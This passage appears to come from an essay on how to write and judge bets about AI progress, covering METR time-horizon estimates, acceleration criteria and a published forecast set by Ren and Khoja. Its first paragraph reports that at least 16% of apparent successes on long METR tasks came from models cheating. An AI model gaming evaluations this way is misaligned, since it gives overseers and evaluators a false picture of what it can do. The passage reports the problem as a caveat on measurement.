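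Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the apparent successes came from some kind of cheating by the model. A judge who thinks this makes the lower end of the interval too high would only have to lower it from 5 hours to below 4 to vote no on capability. Naam would go further and use records of real work, on which horizons are far shorter. The question names METR's tasks, so a judge who agrees with Naam should still vote yes and explain in the written reasons why that result proves little.

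The acceleration condition leaves the judges less discretion, because clause 3 requires them to accept the evaluator's best guess. Without that clause, they would have to choose which curve to fit. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. If the judges used 1.63 instead of METR's figure, the acceleration condition would fail and the answer would become no.

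The median expert forecast of 2047 comes from a 2023 survey, which predates all the developments that satisfy the other indicators. A judge can't update it by guessing what researchers would say now, but the parties could pay for a new survey, which would cost little compared with most of what depends on the answer.

### A published set for comparison

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025), published on 30 December 2025, contains more than thirty dated forecasts, each with a probability and most with stated criteria. One, which overlaps with the capability indicator, gives a 90% probability that AI agents will complete software tasks of eight hours or more at a 50% success rate by the end of March 2027, "per METR's evaluation and/or other publicly available evaluations".

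METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 makes that forecast true about a year early if the central estimate counts. If the whole interval has to be above eight hours, the Opus 4.6 result doesn't settle the question. Ren and Khoja don't say which rule applies. The words "and/or other" also let each side choose the evaluation it prefers, so someone who wanted a "no" could cite Naam's figures. A one-line ranked list of sources would have prevented this.

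Ren and Khoja name the mathematician Daniel Litt as the judge for two of their forecasts about mathematics. One is whether AI can write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by the end of 2029 with at most $100,000 of computing. Litt is well placed to judge this, but they name no replacement for him. Their most distant question is whether historians in 2060 will agree that humanity faced a greater than one-in-three chance of catastrophe. That question is better protected because, if AI historians have become the accepted standard by then, they can decide the answer.

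They also combine criteria differently. Their forecast that AI "hallucinations", or invented facts, will be nearly solved by the end of 2028 can come true in any of three ways: wide agreement that AI systems with internet access almost never invent facts, reliable citation of sources, or a laboratory's demonstration that its model invents facts about a hundredth as often as GPT-4. If each had an independent 20% chance of producing a wrong "yes", the chance of at least one wrong "yes" would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Accepting any one of several signs suits a forecaster who worries that a narrow test will miss a real change, but it suits a race threshold only if a false alarm would do little harm.

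Ren and Khoja, though, cover borderline cases more thoroughly than the illustrative question does. For example, they specify that an AI doesn't hallucinate if it cites a newspaper report that everyone believed but the newspaper later retracted. The race question could include similar examples for company racing, such as a company that keeps its promise but stops publishing the test results needed to verify that.

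### A version that is still open

The answer to the illustrative question is already yes, so two people who want to start a bet in January 2027 need cut-offs that nobody has reached. They could raise the acceleration factor to 3 and count only promises that companies weaken after the bet begins.

The capability threshold is harder to raise, because METR's tasks stop at about 16 hours. One replacement is to take research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and measure the share that a company's agents complete without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the company's share at 13% in March 2026 and 35% in October. Because OpenAI would be grading its own agents, an outside evaluator should check a random sample of the results.

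People could reasonably disagree about whether a cut-off of 70% will be reached by the end of 2027. The success rate rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, which is a 3.6-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the success rate would pass 70% in about June 2027. A doubter might expect the easy gains to run out before then, or the tasks to get harder.
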